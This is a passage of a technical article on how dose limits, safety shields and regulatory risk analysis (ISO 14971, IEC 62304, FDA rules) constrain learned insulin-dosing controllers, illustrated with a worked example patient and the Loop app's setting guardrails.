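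Even when the controller orders the correct dose, the pump can receive the wrong command. The software that translates commands for the pump has about 14,500 lines, and a bug in it that sent a 3-unit bolus twice would make the pump deliver 6 units. GlucOS places a small check after that software. The check compares each outgoing message with the dose the controller ordered, and switches to manual dosing if they don't match. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, it caught every added, missing or altered command. It raised no false alarms in a week of normal use.

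### Limiting a learned dose recommender

A calculation as simple as the standard bolus formula can check a learned controller. PEPPER, a research system from a European project, recommends meal and correction doses to people who use pumps or injections. It learns by case-based reasoning. For each new meal, it looks for a similar past meal, reuses the settings that worked, and adjusts them if glucose ends up too high or too low.

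PEPPER's safety system has four parts: alarms based on a 30-minute glucose forecast, insulin suspension for pump users, advice on how much carbohydrate to eat to treat low blood glucose, and a limit on the recommended dose. Eight adults who inject insulin tried it in a six-week feasibility study. None had a pump, so the suspension feature could not affect their insulin.

Avari, Leal and colleagues, in *Safety and feasibility of the PEPPER adaptive bolus advisor and safety system*, then tested it together with the learned recommender. The dose limit lets the recommender change the correction factor and the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio by up to 30% from the patient's settings. Suppose the example patient, who needs a unit for every 10 grams, eats 60 grams at a glucose of 220 mg/dL with no insulin on board. The standard formula gives 8 units. With both settings 30% lower, the dose rises to

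60/7 + 100/35 = 11.4 units,

and with both 30% higher it falls to 6.2. The limit is lopsided because the formula divides by these settings. It allows 43% more insulin but only 23% less, although too much is the more urgent danger. The extra 3.4 units could lower this patient's glucose by about 170 mg/dL.

The trial's main analysis included 54 adults. Those who completed both phases used PEPPER for 12 weeks and a standard calculator for another 12. The safety system changed 303 recommendations, a median of 5% per participant, and 85% of the changes concerned high glucose. Time in range was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with the standard calculator, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The trial lost ten participants when the pump's manufacturer left the market.

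These results don't show how much the dose limit helped, because the comparison switched the recommender and the safety system on and off together. People also supervised the doses and the learning. Participants could refuse recommendations and accepted 87% of them. Clinicians reviewed the system's cases twice a week, and only 46% of the cases went into the store it learned from.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

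Researchers usually call this kind of limiter a shield when the controller is trained by trial and error. The shield checks the action the learned policy is about to take, and blocks or replaces it if it looks unsafe in the current state. A rule-based shield uses fixed thresholds for glucose and insulin on board. A predictive shield uses a model, often itself a neural network, to forecast the effect of each possible dose.

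Some training methods try to make a shield unnecessary by building safety into the policy. They maximize the reward while keeping average harm during training below a limit. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) tested whether that safety carries over to new patients. The researchers trained policies with eight such methods on one virtual patient from each group, then ran them for a week on others.

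Seven of the eight methods did noticeably worse with new patients, keeping them in range 74–78% of the time, compared with 83–89% for the training patients. Each lost between 8 and 13 percentage points. The eighth method stayed below 40% with both groups. Training on a single patient is a severe test, and a developer who used many would probably see a smaller loss. Still, limiting average harm in training gives little assurance about a patient whose body responds differently.

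The predictive shield forecasts glucose for each of the boluses that the policy rates most highly. It penalizes a dose if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. In virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, this increased time in range by 3 to 8 points for six of the eight methods and slightly reduced it for the other two. The largest gain, 14 points, was in patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump.

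The rule-based shield did worse than the predictive one in most settings, and often worse than no shield. It gave large corrections for high glucose, which caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which pushed glucose back up. The shield started this cycle by adding insulin, which a limiter that can only reduce doses cannot do, so the result is weak evidence against simple limits.

When the policy was poor, the rule-based shield could do better than the predictive one. This type of predictive shield chooses among the policy's suggestions, so if they are all bad, it can only favor the least bad one. A rule that overrides the policy isn't limited to those suggestions. Simplex uses an independent backup for the same reason.

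The predictive shield has other gaps. Its penalties make an unsafe dose less likely but don't forbid it. If a policy would choose a dose 90% of the time, a penalty of 5 on the software's scale would still leave a probability of about 6%. The shield also switches off between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors there made it overreact, so the policy doses without it during the first part of a low. Below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrate.

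### When the forecast fails along with the controller

The same study proves a guarantee for its predictive shield that holds only if the forecasts are reliable. The shield blocks any dose forecast to bring glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the hypoglycemia limit. If the forecast is no more than 10 mg/dL too high with 99% probability, a permitted dose keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL with at least 99% probability.

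In the simulator, the typical error of the two-hour forecasts was about 4.4 mg/dL. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 1% of the time. Glucose in real people is much harder to forecast. Avari and colleagues measured a typical error of 29 mg/dL for PEPPER's forecasts, which covered only 30 minutes. With errors of that size, a forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high over a third of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require a margin of 48 mg/dL, and the shield would then block any dose with a forecast below 118 mg/dL, which is just under the example patient's target of 120.

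A shield is most valuable when its errors are independent of the controller's. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous dose in 1% of decisions and the shield misses 1% of those doses. A dangerous dose then gets through once in 10,000 decisions. If both rely on the same misleading information and the shield misses half of the dangerous doses, one gets through every 200 decisions.

The two programs are likely to share errors, partly because they usually read the same sensor. In the January 2026 study, the forecaster also learned from the same simulator as the policies, using glucose records that a trained policy had produced. Such records contain few examples of large, inappropriate doses, so the forecasts may be least accurate when the policy makes a serious mistake. If the large doses in the records mostly accompany meals, the forecaster may learn to associate large doses with rising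 glucose. The researchers warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* tries to account for forecast errors by measuring them as the system runs and widening its shield's safety margin when recent forecasts have been poor. If a proposed dose fails the safety test, the software searches for the largest reduced dose that passes, and gives no insulin if it finds none. The adjusted margin works as long as the next errors resemble the recent ones, which is doubtful when a patient falls ill or a sensor starts to fail.

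The shield's 30-minute forecast, like the pregnancy controller's 45-minute one, is too short to include much of the harm from an overdose. After 30 minutes, a 3-unit bolus on a four-hour curve has lowered the example patient's glucose by 18 mg/dL out of an eventual 150. The shield also skips the forecast when glucose is high and rising, which is when the policy is likely to propose its largest doses. As printed, one of the two tests becomes easier to pass as uncertainty grows, because it adds the error margin to the forecast trend instead of subtracting it, but this may be a misprint.

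The simple rules applied after the forecast include caps on insulin on board and on late-night delivery. Three virtual adults had glucose in range 87.9% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 6.1% of the time. The 6.1% was much lower than the 10–25% with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, but still above the recommended maximum of 4%.

### Learning behind a shield

Developers can add a shield after training, as the January 2026 study did, or keep it active while the policy learns. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, which Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues presented in July 2026, uses the second approach. A policy has to try different doses to learn, and the shield moves each trial dose into a set it classifies as safe. The rule for that set limits how fast glucose may approach 90 mg/dL. If the margin above 90 may shrink by a tenth per step, then a patient at 120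 has a margin of 30 and may go no lower than 117 at the next step.

Each step lasts one minute, so the rule is a weak check on insulin. A unit of insulin lowers the example patient's glucose by only about 0.01 mg/dL in its first minute. Penalties for poor results over a longer period probably protected the patients more. Across ten virtual adults, a policy without safety constraints spent 15.6% of the time below 90 mg/dL. One of the two constrained designs reduced this to 7.5%, but time between 90 and 140 mg/dL also fell, from 42.7% to 39.0%.

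A policy that learns behind a shield may come to depend on it. As with clipping, training does not discourage the policy from proposing excessive doses if it receives the reward for the safe ones that replace them. The policy may also never encounter low glucose, and so never learn how to respond. The combination performs well in the simulator, but the policy relies on the shield for part of the task.

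The dependence becomes dangerous when the shield changes. Suppose a policy has learned to request the maximum dose whenever glucose is above 200 mg/dL, and the ceiling is 2 units. Two units happens to be the right dose for the example patient at 220 mg/dL. If a clinician later raises the ceiling to 4 units during an illness, the policy will request 4, and after the illness has passed the same request could take glucose to 20 mg/dL.

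Penalizing excessive proposals, the remedy for clipping, also reduces the policy's dependence on the shield. Developers can check for any remaining dependence by running the trained policy in the simulator with the shield off. If time below 70 mg/dL rises sharply, the policy relies on the shield and needs to be retrained and retested whenever the shield changes. Adding the shield only after training avoids this dependence, but the policy has then been trained without the shield's interventions. Developers would need to test that combination too, preferably with patients whose bodies respond differently from those in the training data.

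## How the limits are justified in a risk analysis

A manufacturer that puts dose limits around a learned controller in a medical device must record which danger each limit addresses, how its engineers know the limit works, and what danger remains. This record is the risk management file, and the international standard ISO 14971 describes how to produce it. Jos van Vroonhoven, convener of the working group on the standard, explains the process in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*.

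### From hazard to harm

The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. In a pump, the hazard is the insulin, which is harmless while it stays in the reservoir. A sequence of events, such as a wrong forecast followed by a large dose, can create a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to the hazard. Harm is the injury that may follow, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

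Analysts may split the probability into two parts:

P = P₁ × P₂.

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it leads to harm. Two unneeded units at 120 mg/dL put the example patient in the same hazardous situation at noon and at 3 am, but P₂ is much higher at night because the patient may sleep through the alarm. The same situation can lead to different harms, from half an hour of shakiness to a seizure. Van Vroonhoven advises assessing each harm separately, because a frequent mild harm can be a larger risk than a rare severe one.

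Before the analysis starts, the manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable, so that the results can't influence the criteria. If a risk is too high, the engineers add control measures and estimate it again. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. If it is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the device's benefits outweigh it. If that argument fails, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict who may use it, or abandon it.

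### Where a dose ceiling ranks among the controls

Under ISO 14971, the first choice is a design in which the hazardous situation cannot occur, such as equipment whose high-voltage parts nobody can touch. Protective measures, including barriers and alarms, are the second choice. They leave the hazard in place but reduce the probability or severity of harm. Warnings, instructions and training come last.

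It makes more sense to treat a software ceiling as a protective measure than as inherently safe design, and to examine in the risk file what happens if it fails. This applies even when the network has no way to express a dose above the maximum, because the pump still holds enough insulin to kill, and only code, which may contain errors, prevents it from delivering that much. An inherently safe pump would hold too little insulin to do serious harm, but the example patient would empty it within a few hours on basal insulin alone and would then be at risk of ketoacidosis.

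A manufacturer's risk analysis might list the same dose ceiling as the control for a network error, a mistyped bolus and a repeated command. Each risk would look well controlled, yet one bug in the limiter could remove the protection from all three. ISO 14971 therefore also requires manufacturers to evaluate the overall residual risk, and van Vroonhoven says that a control shared by two independent risks might prove unacceptable at that stage.

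### One entry for the example patient

The entry below is an illustration and does not come from a manufacturer's file. It uses the fixed ceiling of four times the basal rate and the insulin-on-board limit from the earlier examples, with a four-hour insulin curve.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Insulin |
| Sequence of events | The patient is asleep at 120 mg/dL. The network meets an unfamiliar pattern of readings and proposes 25 units at every five-minute step. |
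| Hazardous situation | The patient has far more active insulin than glucose and food justify. |
| Harm and severity | Severe hypoglycemia, with seizure or death. Highest severity level. |
| Probability of the network error | Unknown. The analysis assumes that the error occurs. |
| Control 1: fixed ceiling | At most 4 units per hour, or a third of a unit per step. |
| Control 2: insulin-on-board limit | Nothing above basal unless the glucose reading justifies more active insulin. |
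| Verification | Exhaustive test of the ceiling. Boundary tests of the insulin-on-board limit. Simulation with a faulty network. Measurement of the insulin the pump delivers. |
| Residual risk | Overdose if the sensor reads too high or the patient's settings are wrong. |
| New risk | Too little insulin during illness, or after the software has counted insulin that never reached the body. |

The entry contains no estimate for a pump without the limits. Van Vroonhoven discourages such estimates when a control is always part of the design, because they describe a device that nobody will use.

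### Verifying the two limits

ISO 14971 requires engineers to verify both that each risk control is present in the device as specified and that it reduces the risk.

The fixed ceiling is unusually easy to check. If the proposed dose is a 32-bit number, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, including infinity and the code for "not a number". A computer can run the limiter on each one within minutes and confirm that no output exceeds a third of a unit. Repeating the test for 300 basal settings would still be manageable.

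The network cannot be tested this way. If its input is the past hour of glucose readings, given as 12 whole numbers between 40 and 400, there are about 5 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, and even an enormous test program would cover a negligible share of them.

The insulin-on-board limit falls between these two cases. Its formula is short, but its result depends on hours of dosing history, so engineers have to choose their tests. At 220 mg/dL, the limit should allow the example patient 2 units above basal with no insulin on board, half a unit with 1.5 units on board, and nothing with 2 units. The tests should also cover a gap in the dosing record and a change to the pump's clock. If the clock jumped forward an hour just after a 4-unit bolus, a program that failed to correct for the jump would treat a third of the bolus as already used and could allow 1.3 extra units.

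The engineers can check that the limits reduce the risk by replacing the network with code that always requests 25 units and running it in the simulator with both limits active. This test is harsher than the GlucOS experiment, where the tenfold doses still followed the network's timing. They should then run a bench test with a real pump, because the simulator shows only the dose that the software ordered.

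### What the controls leave, and what they add

The faulty network in the entry does no harm if the sensor is accurate and the settings are correct. Glucose is at target, so the insulin-on-board limit allows only the basal rate, whatever dose the network outputs.

If the sensor is stuck at 220 when glucose is really 120, the two limits still allow the 4.6 extra units over three hours from the earlier example. The entry's severity therefore stays at the highest level, and the controls reduce only the probability.

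This is still a gain, because the manufacturer now has a probability it can measure. Nobody knows how often the network will propose 25 units to a sleeping patient, but engineers can find out how often a sensor reads 100 mg/dL too high by comparing thousands of readings with laboratory blood tests. They shouldn't multiply that figure by a small probability of network error, because even a network that works perfectly would order extra insulin if the sensor showed 220 mg/dL.

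ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to check whether a control creates new risks. On a day when illness triples the example patient's insulin needs, the fixed ceiling permits the necessary 3 units per hour. The insulin-on-board limit is stricter because it counts all insulin above the programmed basal rate as extra. The 2 extra units per hour keep about 3.4 extra units active, which the limit allows only when glucose is about 170 mg/dL above target. Glucose would therefore settle near 290 mg/dL until someone changes the settings. If needs only doubled, it would settle near 205 mg/dL.

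If the tube is blocked, the software still counts insulin that never reached the body. After the user replaces the tube, the limit may therefore hold back insulin that the patient urgently needs.

Neither limit helps if the network orders too little insulin, because the lowest permitted dose is zero. Underdelivery therefore needs its own entry in the risk analysis, with its own controls, such as an alert for prolonged high glucose or a maximum duration for automatic suspension. According to FDA (2025), Medtronic's predictive suspension feature can stop insulin for at least 30 minutes and at most two hours, and the user can restart delivery at any time.

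### The argument from severity

Risk analysts have long disagreed about how to handle the probability of a software error. Engineers can measure how often worn parts fail, but a bug produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* concludes that analysts should usually evaluate software risks by the severity of the harm alone. ISO's (2020) general companion guide to ISO 14971 also has a section on risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

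The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, suggests that new software developed to a good standard, with tests that run nearly all of its code, should fail in no more than 1% of uses, and proven software in no more than 0.1%. These are rough orders of magnitude, and they don't suit a controller that acts every five minutes. If each dosing decision counts as a use, a 1% failure rate means almost three faulty decisions a day, and a 0.1% rate means about two a week.

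To establish with 95% confidence that a network errs grossly in fewer than one in a million decisions, a manufacturer would need 3 million decisions without a gross error, or about 28 years of continuous use by a single patient. Many patients together could supply that data, but at one error per million decisions, 100,000 users would still experience about 29 gross errors a day in total. The evidence also applies only to the network that produced it, so the manufacturer would have to restart the count after retraining.

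A dose limit lets the manufacturer avoid this estimate. The manufacturer assumes that the network will fail, calculates the most insulin the limiter could then allow, and checks whether the patient could survive that dose. The answer depends on a few lines of code that engineers can test completely and on well-understood facts about insulin.

The argument must consider the total dose, because each permitted step looks harmless by itself. A gross error in a network may well last, since the conditions that caused it are often still present five minutes later. At four times basal, the excess reaches 1 unit after 20 minutes, enough to take the patient from 120 to 70. The fixed ceiling by itself therefore supports a claim of safety only for faults shorter than 20 minutes, and a sleeping patient can't be expected to notice a fault in that time.

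If the total dose the limits permit is harmful, the risk again depends on the probability of a network error, which the manufacturer wanted to avoid estimating. The manufacturer then has to add a limit on the total, show that something will reliably stop the fault in time, or produce evidence about the network itself. A risk analysis entry that lists only "maximum dose per command" as the control omits the duration, which is the most important number.

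### Safety classes and separation

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, sorts software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to. Class A software can't contribute to an unacceptable risk, class B could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C could contribute to serious injury or death. A higher class requires more detailed design records and more testing.

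To assign a class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. The 2006 edition worded this so broadly that some auditors demanded that manufacturers assume a 100% probability of failure throughout the risk analysis. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) made the classification more explicitly risk-based, and the Johner Institute notes that the assumption now applies only to choosing the class.

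The Johner Institute explains in its guide to the classes that the component with the highest class determines the class of the whole system, but controls outside the software, such as a hardware circuit or an independent software system, can lower that class. So if a separate limiter keeps the network from causing serious harm, it seems the manufacturer could move the network to a lower class, which requires less paperwork.

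For an insulin pump, a fixed dose ceiling usually isn't enough to lower the network's safety class. A network behind the example patient's fixed ceiling could still deliver 9 unneeded units in three hours. Even a perfect upper limit wouldn't stop the network from withholding insulin until the patient developed ketoacidosis. The network stays in class C unless other external controls deal with both overdelivery and underdelivery.

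Separation is still worthwhile, because the severity argument holds only if a fault in the network can't disable the limiter. If both run on one processor, the manufacturer has to show that the design prevents this, for example with protected memory and a timer that cuts delivery to a safe rate if the limiter doesn't respond. Using two processors makes this easier to show, although a fault in a shared power supply or clock can still make both fail.

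The next edition of IEC 62304 may soon replace these classes with two levels, the lower corresponding to class A and the higher to classes B and C (NSF, *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition*, 2025). It was still at the committee-draft stage in spring 2026, according to the project entry for IEC's *Health software*. The change would probably make little difference to a dosing network, which is normally in class C already.

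### Rules for closed-loop devices

IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically in response. FDA's nonbinding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends following that standard or an equivalent method, and it names insulin delivery among its examples.

Under the standard, a manufacturer specifies how the controlled quantity should respond. For glucose, this includes how long a correction takes, how far glucose overshoots the target, and how far it remains from the target afterwards. The manufacturer lists the disturbances that could upset this response, such as meals and exercise, and shows how the controller handles them. The manufacturer also defines a fallback mode, which the device enters when it detects a fault. A pump might fall back to delivering insulin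 at the preset basal rate.

FDA's guidance is more specific about dose limits than the regulation. It suggests that manufacturers consider upper and lower limits on delivery, a limit on how fast delivery may change, and a limit on the total over time, including what the body has not yet responded to. The last is effectively an insulin-on-board limit. The agency adds that not every constraint suits every device. A limit on the rate of change needs particular care in a pump, because such a limit forced insulin delivery when the tail-risk controller had proposed none.

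FDA also recommends telling the user when delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without achieving its purpose. The example patient's controller might deliver at the ceiling for an hour while glucose stays at 250 mg/dL. The cause could be a large meal, an illness or a blocked tube. The limiter can't distinguish between them, but an alert lets a person check. A closed loop can also mask a problem by delivering more and more insulin to keep glucose normal. No glucose alarm will sound in that case, so FDA recommends showing the user how much insulin the device has delivered.

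Another recommendation is to set conditions that the device must meet before automation starts. Medtronic's SmartGuard controller, for example, needs five consecutive hours of insulin delivery history and at least two days of total daily doses. Such conditions protect the limit as well as the controller, because a limit calculated from a patient's history is only as reliable as that history.

In the guidance, FDA says that it does not intend to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and invites manufacturers to discuss their designs and test plans with the agency. But it asks them to describe the model, its training and its data, and to explain how the patients in those data represent the people who will use the device.

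### Guidance for machine learning

Two guides apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. The American standards body AAMI published TIR34971 in 2023, and ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which builds on it, in June 2026. The ISO document excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, but this exclusion doesn't affect the dosing networks described here.

Neither guide changes the risk management process. In the final draft, ISO states that the new specification adds no requirements to ISO 14971. The specification adds detail about where errors come from and who should look for them. The risk team should include people who understand the training data and what the data mean in clinical practice, and people trained in simulation and algorithm testing. The developers should also set the model's acceptance criteria before they see any test results.

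The most useful part is probably a 15-row table that links hazards to sequences of events, harms and possible controls. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) reports that the table is much longer than its equivalent in TIR34971 and covers topics including poor data, bias, excessive trust in the device, and overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

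This detail belongs in the sequence of events in the example patient's entry. "The network meets an unfamiliar pattern" could mean that the training data included few nights after heavy exercise, or that the network learned the quirks of one simulator. The fixed ceiling works the same way in both cases, but the manufacturer would respond differently, by collecting data from active patients in the first case and by training on a wider range of virtual patients in the second. Both measures matter because errors within the limits can still hurt the patient.

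NSF, a standards and certification organization, also finds weaknesses. The specification lists problems such as drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but doesn't say how to measure them or how much is too much. It is also written for models with a limited range of outputs and a known right answer. A dosing network with a ceiling has a limited range of outputs, but nobody can say afterwards exactly what dose would have been right. The manufacturer therefore has to judge the network by the glucose levels that follow.

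### The FDA's special controls

The US regulation for these controllers began in July 2019, when Tandem Diabetes Care asked the FDA to classify its controller, Control-IQ. The agency did so that December, and its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added the result to federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. Glycemic controllers are in class II, the middle of three US risk classes, which are unrelated to the software classes in IEC 62304. A manufacturer can market a new controller by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one and meets a list of special controls.

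Under the requirement closest to dose limits, the manufacturer must document its risk control measures, explain how they affect the device's essential performance, and supply a traceability analysis. The analysis must show that every hazard is adequately controlled and that the manufacturer has validated every control in the final device design. For the example entry, it would connect the overdose hazard to the 4-unit ceiling, the ceiling to a written software requirement, and that requirement to a test. Because the rule refers to the final design, a test on an early prototype isn't enough.

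The manufacturer must also provide clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic conditions. Such data are a poor guide to rare disasters, as the small trials of learned controllers showed, so the FDA can require data collection after the product goes on sale to watch for rare adverse events. The label must describe the safety results, including how often severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis occurred.

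Other special controls cover the connections between devices. The controller must maintain safe therapy when communication fails, and must normally use only glucose sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose. It must also store the commands it issues and the confirmations it receives. The rule doesn't require a record of doses that the network proposed and the limiter reduced, so a manufacturer could comply without tracking how often the limiter intervenes.

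The regulation doesn't name a maximum dose. For "patient harm due to inappropriate drug delivery", FDA lists clinical data, software validation, user training and information about compatible drugs as the mitigation measures. FDA doesn't explain why it sets no maximum, but people's needs differ too much for a single national limit to protect everyone.

This flexibility makes the limits hard for outsiders to judge. The public description of SmartGuard mentions "several layers of 'safeguards'" against giving too much or too little insulin, but gives no figures for them. FDA reviewers may well see more in the confidential submission, but independent researchers can't work out from the public description how much unneeded insulin the system could deliver in a night.

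### When a change needs a new review

A clinician can raise a patient's maximum basal rate within the device's range without permission from the FDA, which has already reviewed that range. The same applies when a controller such as the Omnipod 5 re-estimates the user's daily insulin, because it follows a fixed procedure and the device itself does not change.

When the manufacturer changes the software, however, a device cleared as substantially equivalent generally needs a new submission, called a 510(k), if the change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. FDA guidance on software changes emphasizes new or modified risk controls for situations that could cause significant harm. Raising a built-in dose ceiling would almost certainly require a new submission. Lowering one might too, since patients with high insulin needs could then receive too little.

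Even a modest change can require review. In 2025, Insulet added a glucose target of 100 mg/dL to the Omnipod 5, whose lowest target had been 110. For the example patient, the lower target adds 0.2 units to each correction and raises any insulin-on-board limit calculated from the target by the same amount. FDA took 176 days to clear the update and accepted a simulated trial in which results at the new target were not inferior to real users' results at 110. The trial is reasonable evidence about average glucose control, though it depends on the simulator's accuracy, and weaker evidence about rare events.

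The same update lets users stay in automated mode after they acknowledge an alert that the summary calls "ADR". This probably stands for automated delivery restriction, the Omnipod warning that delivery has been at zero or at its maximum for too long. If so, the review also covered what the system does after it has been at a limit for a while.

Retraining a network can change its response to any situation, even if the equations, the inputs and the dose range stay the same. The tests of the fixed ceiling remain valid because they don't depend on the network. Evidence about glucose control and claims that the network seldom makes errors within the limits don't automatically carry over to the retrained network. A manufacturer would normally have to assume that a retrained dosing network needs a new 510(k).

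Since the end of 2022, US law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits with the device a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect risk. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

A plan for a dosing network might allow retraining on new patient data while the inputs, the dose range and both limits stay the same. Each new version would have to match the old one, including on time below 70 mg/dL, in patients whose data were not used in training, and pass a simulation with the limiter switched off. Such a plan fits well with ISO/TS 24971-2, under which, NSF reports, manufacturers are expected to define in advance what triggers retraining, when they will return to an earlier version, and how they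 will track models and data.

A plan to raise the dose ceiling would be much harder to justify than one that changes only the network, because the case for changing the network without a new review depends largely on the limits staying fixed. If both can change under the same plan, the manufacturer has to show that every permitted combination of network and limits is safe. A network that keeps learning inside each user's pump is even harder to justify, because the manufacturer can't test versions that don't yet exist. It can test the procedure that produces them and show that the limiter would keep even the worst version's doses within the limits, but this protects the user only if the total insulin the limits allow is safe.

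## How the value of a limit is chosen

Engineers can prove that a limit holds without knowing whether its value is sensible. A limit high enough for the people who need the most insulin is dangerous for those who need the least, while one low enough to be safe for everyone leaves many people with untreated high glucose.

Insulin needs vary widely between patients. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Starting Settings for Tandem AID Systems* suggests pump settings for daily insulin totals that, by its formulas, range from 10 to 200 units. A small child might need 10 units a day, and an adult with type 2 diabetes whose body responds poorly to insulin might need 200. The suggested basal rate is 0.2 units per hour for the child and 4.2 for the adult. One unit lowers the child's glucose by about 170 mg/dL and the adult's by 9.

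If both had the example patient's ceiling of 4 units per hour, it would not quite cover the adult's background insulin, let alone a correction. An hour at that ceiling would give the child 3.8 unneeded units, enough in principle to lower glucose by almost 650 mg/dL.

Some manufacturers deal with this partly by restricting who may use the device. In an earlier user guide, Tandem Diabetes Care ruled out Control-IQ for anyone who needed less than 10 units of insulin a day or weighed less than 55 pounds (25 kg). The FDA says that people whose correction factor is above 200 mg/dL per unit should not use the Accu-Chek Solo pump. The limit still has to suit each person who can use the device.

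### Scaling a limit to the person

Tandem's starting settings all come from the total daily insulin. Half of it is basal insulin, spread over 24 hours, and the other settings follow by division:

basal rate = daily total / 48

correction factor = 1700 / daily total

grams of carbohydrate per unit = 450 / daily total.

These formulas show why so many developers express a ceiling as a multiple of the basal rate. If a person receives one hour's basal insulin that the body doesn't need, glucose can fall by

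basal rate × correction factor = (daily total / 48) × (1700 / daily total) ≈ 35 mg/dL.

The total daily insulin dose cancels out, so a ceiling of four times the basal rate allows the same glucose error in the child and the adult, about 106 mg/dL for each hour at the ceiling.

This works only for people who fit the formulas. The example patient has a basal rate of 1 unit per hour, which under the formulas implies a correction factor of 35. The patient's actual factor is 50, so the same ceiling could lower their glucose by 150 mg/dL per hour. A developer who chooses the multiple for an average person sets it too high for some users.

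People who have been injecting insulin have no daily pump total to start from. Tandem suggests taking 75% of their daily injected total, and perhaps averaging it with half a unit per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram person who injects 60 units a day, the two figures are 45 and 35 units, which average 40. Weight is a poor guide by itself, since the rule would give 200 units a day, which some adults need, only to a person weighing 400 kilograms.

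Sources also disagree on the multiple, even for systems built on the same algorithm. BCDiabetes' *Loop app configuration*, from a Canadian clinic, says that users of Loop, an open-source controller for the iPhone, typically start with a maximum of three times their highest basal rate. ADCES (2026), a July comparison of pumps by the US association of diabetes educators, lists five times as the recommended setting for twiist, which runs a version of Loop. LoopKit's *Therapy Settings*, Loop's own documentation, gives a recommended range that ends at 6.4 times.

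| Source | Example patient's ceiling (units per hour) | Unneeded insulin in one hour (units) | Possible fall in glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCDiabetes | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| ADCES | 5 | 4 | 200 |
| LoopKit | 6.4 | 5.4 | 270 |

The lowest of these is a cautious starting point, and the highest is the largest value a user can choose without a warning, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they show how much is left to judgment. If illness tripled the example patient's needs, a ceiling of 3 units per hour would cover the basal insulin and leave nothing for corrections.

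### The guardrails in Loop

A limit calculated from a person's settings is unreliable if the settings are wrong, so Loop also limits the settings. It has absolute bounds, which the user can't cross, and a narrower recommended range. A value outside the recommended range but within the absolute bounds appears in yellow and brings up a warning that the user must acknowledge.

| Setting | Lowest allowed | Recommended | Highest allowed |
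|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose safety limit (mg/dL) | 67 | 74–80 | 110 |
| Target range (mg/dL) | 87 | 100–115 | 180 |
| Carbohydrate per unit (grams) | 2 | 4–28 | 150 |
| Correction factor (mg/dL per unit) | 10 | 16–399 | 500 |

Tidepool, a US nonprofit, turned Loop into a commercial product, Tidepool Loop, which the FDA cleared in January 2023. The clearance record in Innolitics' *Tidepool Loop* gives the same bounds for the two glucose settings and describes how the software uses them. Before dosing, the software forecasts glucose for six hours, about as long as the insulin acts. The forecast must stay above the glucose safety limit for the first three hours. The required minimum then rises steadily to the middle of the target range at six hours.

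How Tidepool chose these values is less clear. DiSimone (2019), in *Tidepool Loop v1.0*, told the FDA that Tidepool would add minimums, maximums and warnings to provide "medically appropriate guardrails", and left the details to a separate safety plan. DiSimone does explain one restriction. Tidepool removed an insulin curve that let users enter a duration as short as two hours, because insulin doesn't stop acting that soon.

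The ceiling on the basal rate gives a hint of its own origin. By Tandem's formulas, someone with a basal rate of 1 unit per hour needs a unit for every 9.4 grams of carbohydrate, so a 60-gram meal takes exactly 6.4 units. Loop's recommended maximum may therefore be the rate that covers a 60-gram meal within an hour. LoopKit doesn't say so, and the match could be a coincidence. But the absolute maximum uses the same kind of sum, 70 divided by the grams of carbohydrate per unit, which is 7 units per hour for the example patient. (LoopKit says the pump's own maximum applies if it is higher. It presumably means lower, since the formula would otherwise hardly ever matter.)

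The guardrails catch some gross errors. Core Human Factors' *Human Factors Validation study for Tidepool Loop Mobile Application* (2020) lists 57 kinds of known problem among users of the open-source version. In one case, someone entered a carbohydrate ratio of 0.8 instead of 8.0, which turns a dose of 7.5 units for a 60-gram meal into 75. Loop would reject that entry because its lower bound is 2. According to LoopKit, the bounds also stop people from entering a value in the wrong glucose unit. The example patient's correction factor of 50 mg/dL is 2.8 in mmol/L, the unit many countries use. Typing 2.8 into a pump set to mg/dL would make every correction 18 times too large.

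But bounds wide enough for everybody also allow values that are wrong for one person. If the parent of the child who needs one unit for every 45 grams enters 45, Loop warns that the value is outside the recommended range. If the parent misplaces the decimal point and enters 4.5, which would make every meal bolus ten times too large, no warning appears. The same mistake changes the child's correction factor from 170 to 17, which is also inside the recommended range. The maximum bolus might still limit the damage. Checking the settings against each other would work better, because a correction factor of 17 implies a daily total of 100 units, and this child uses 10.

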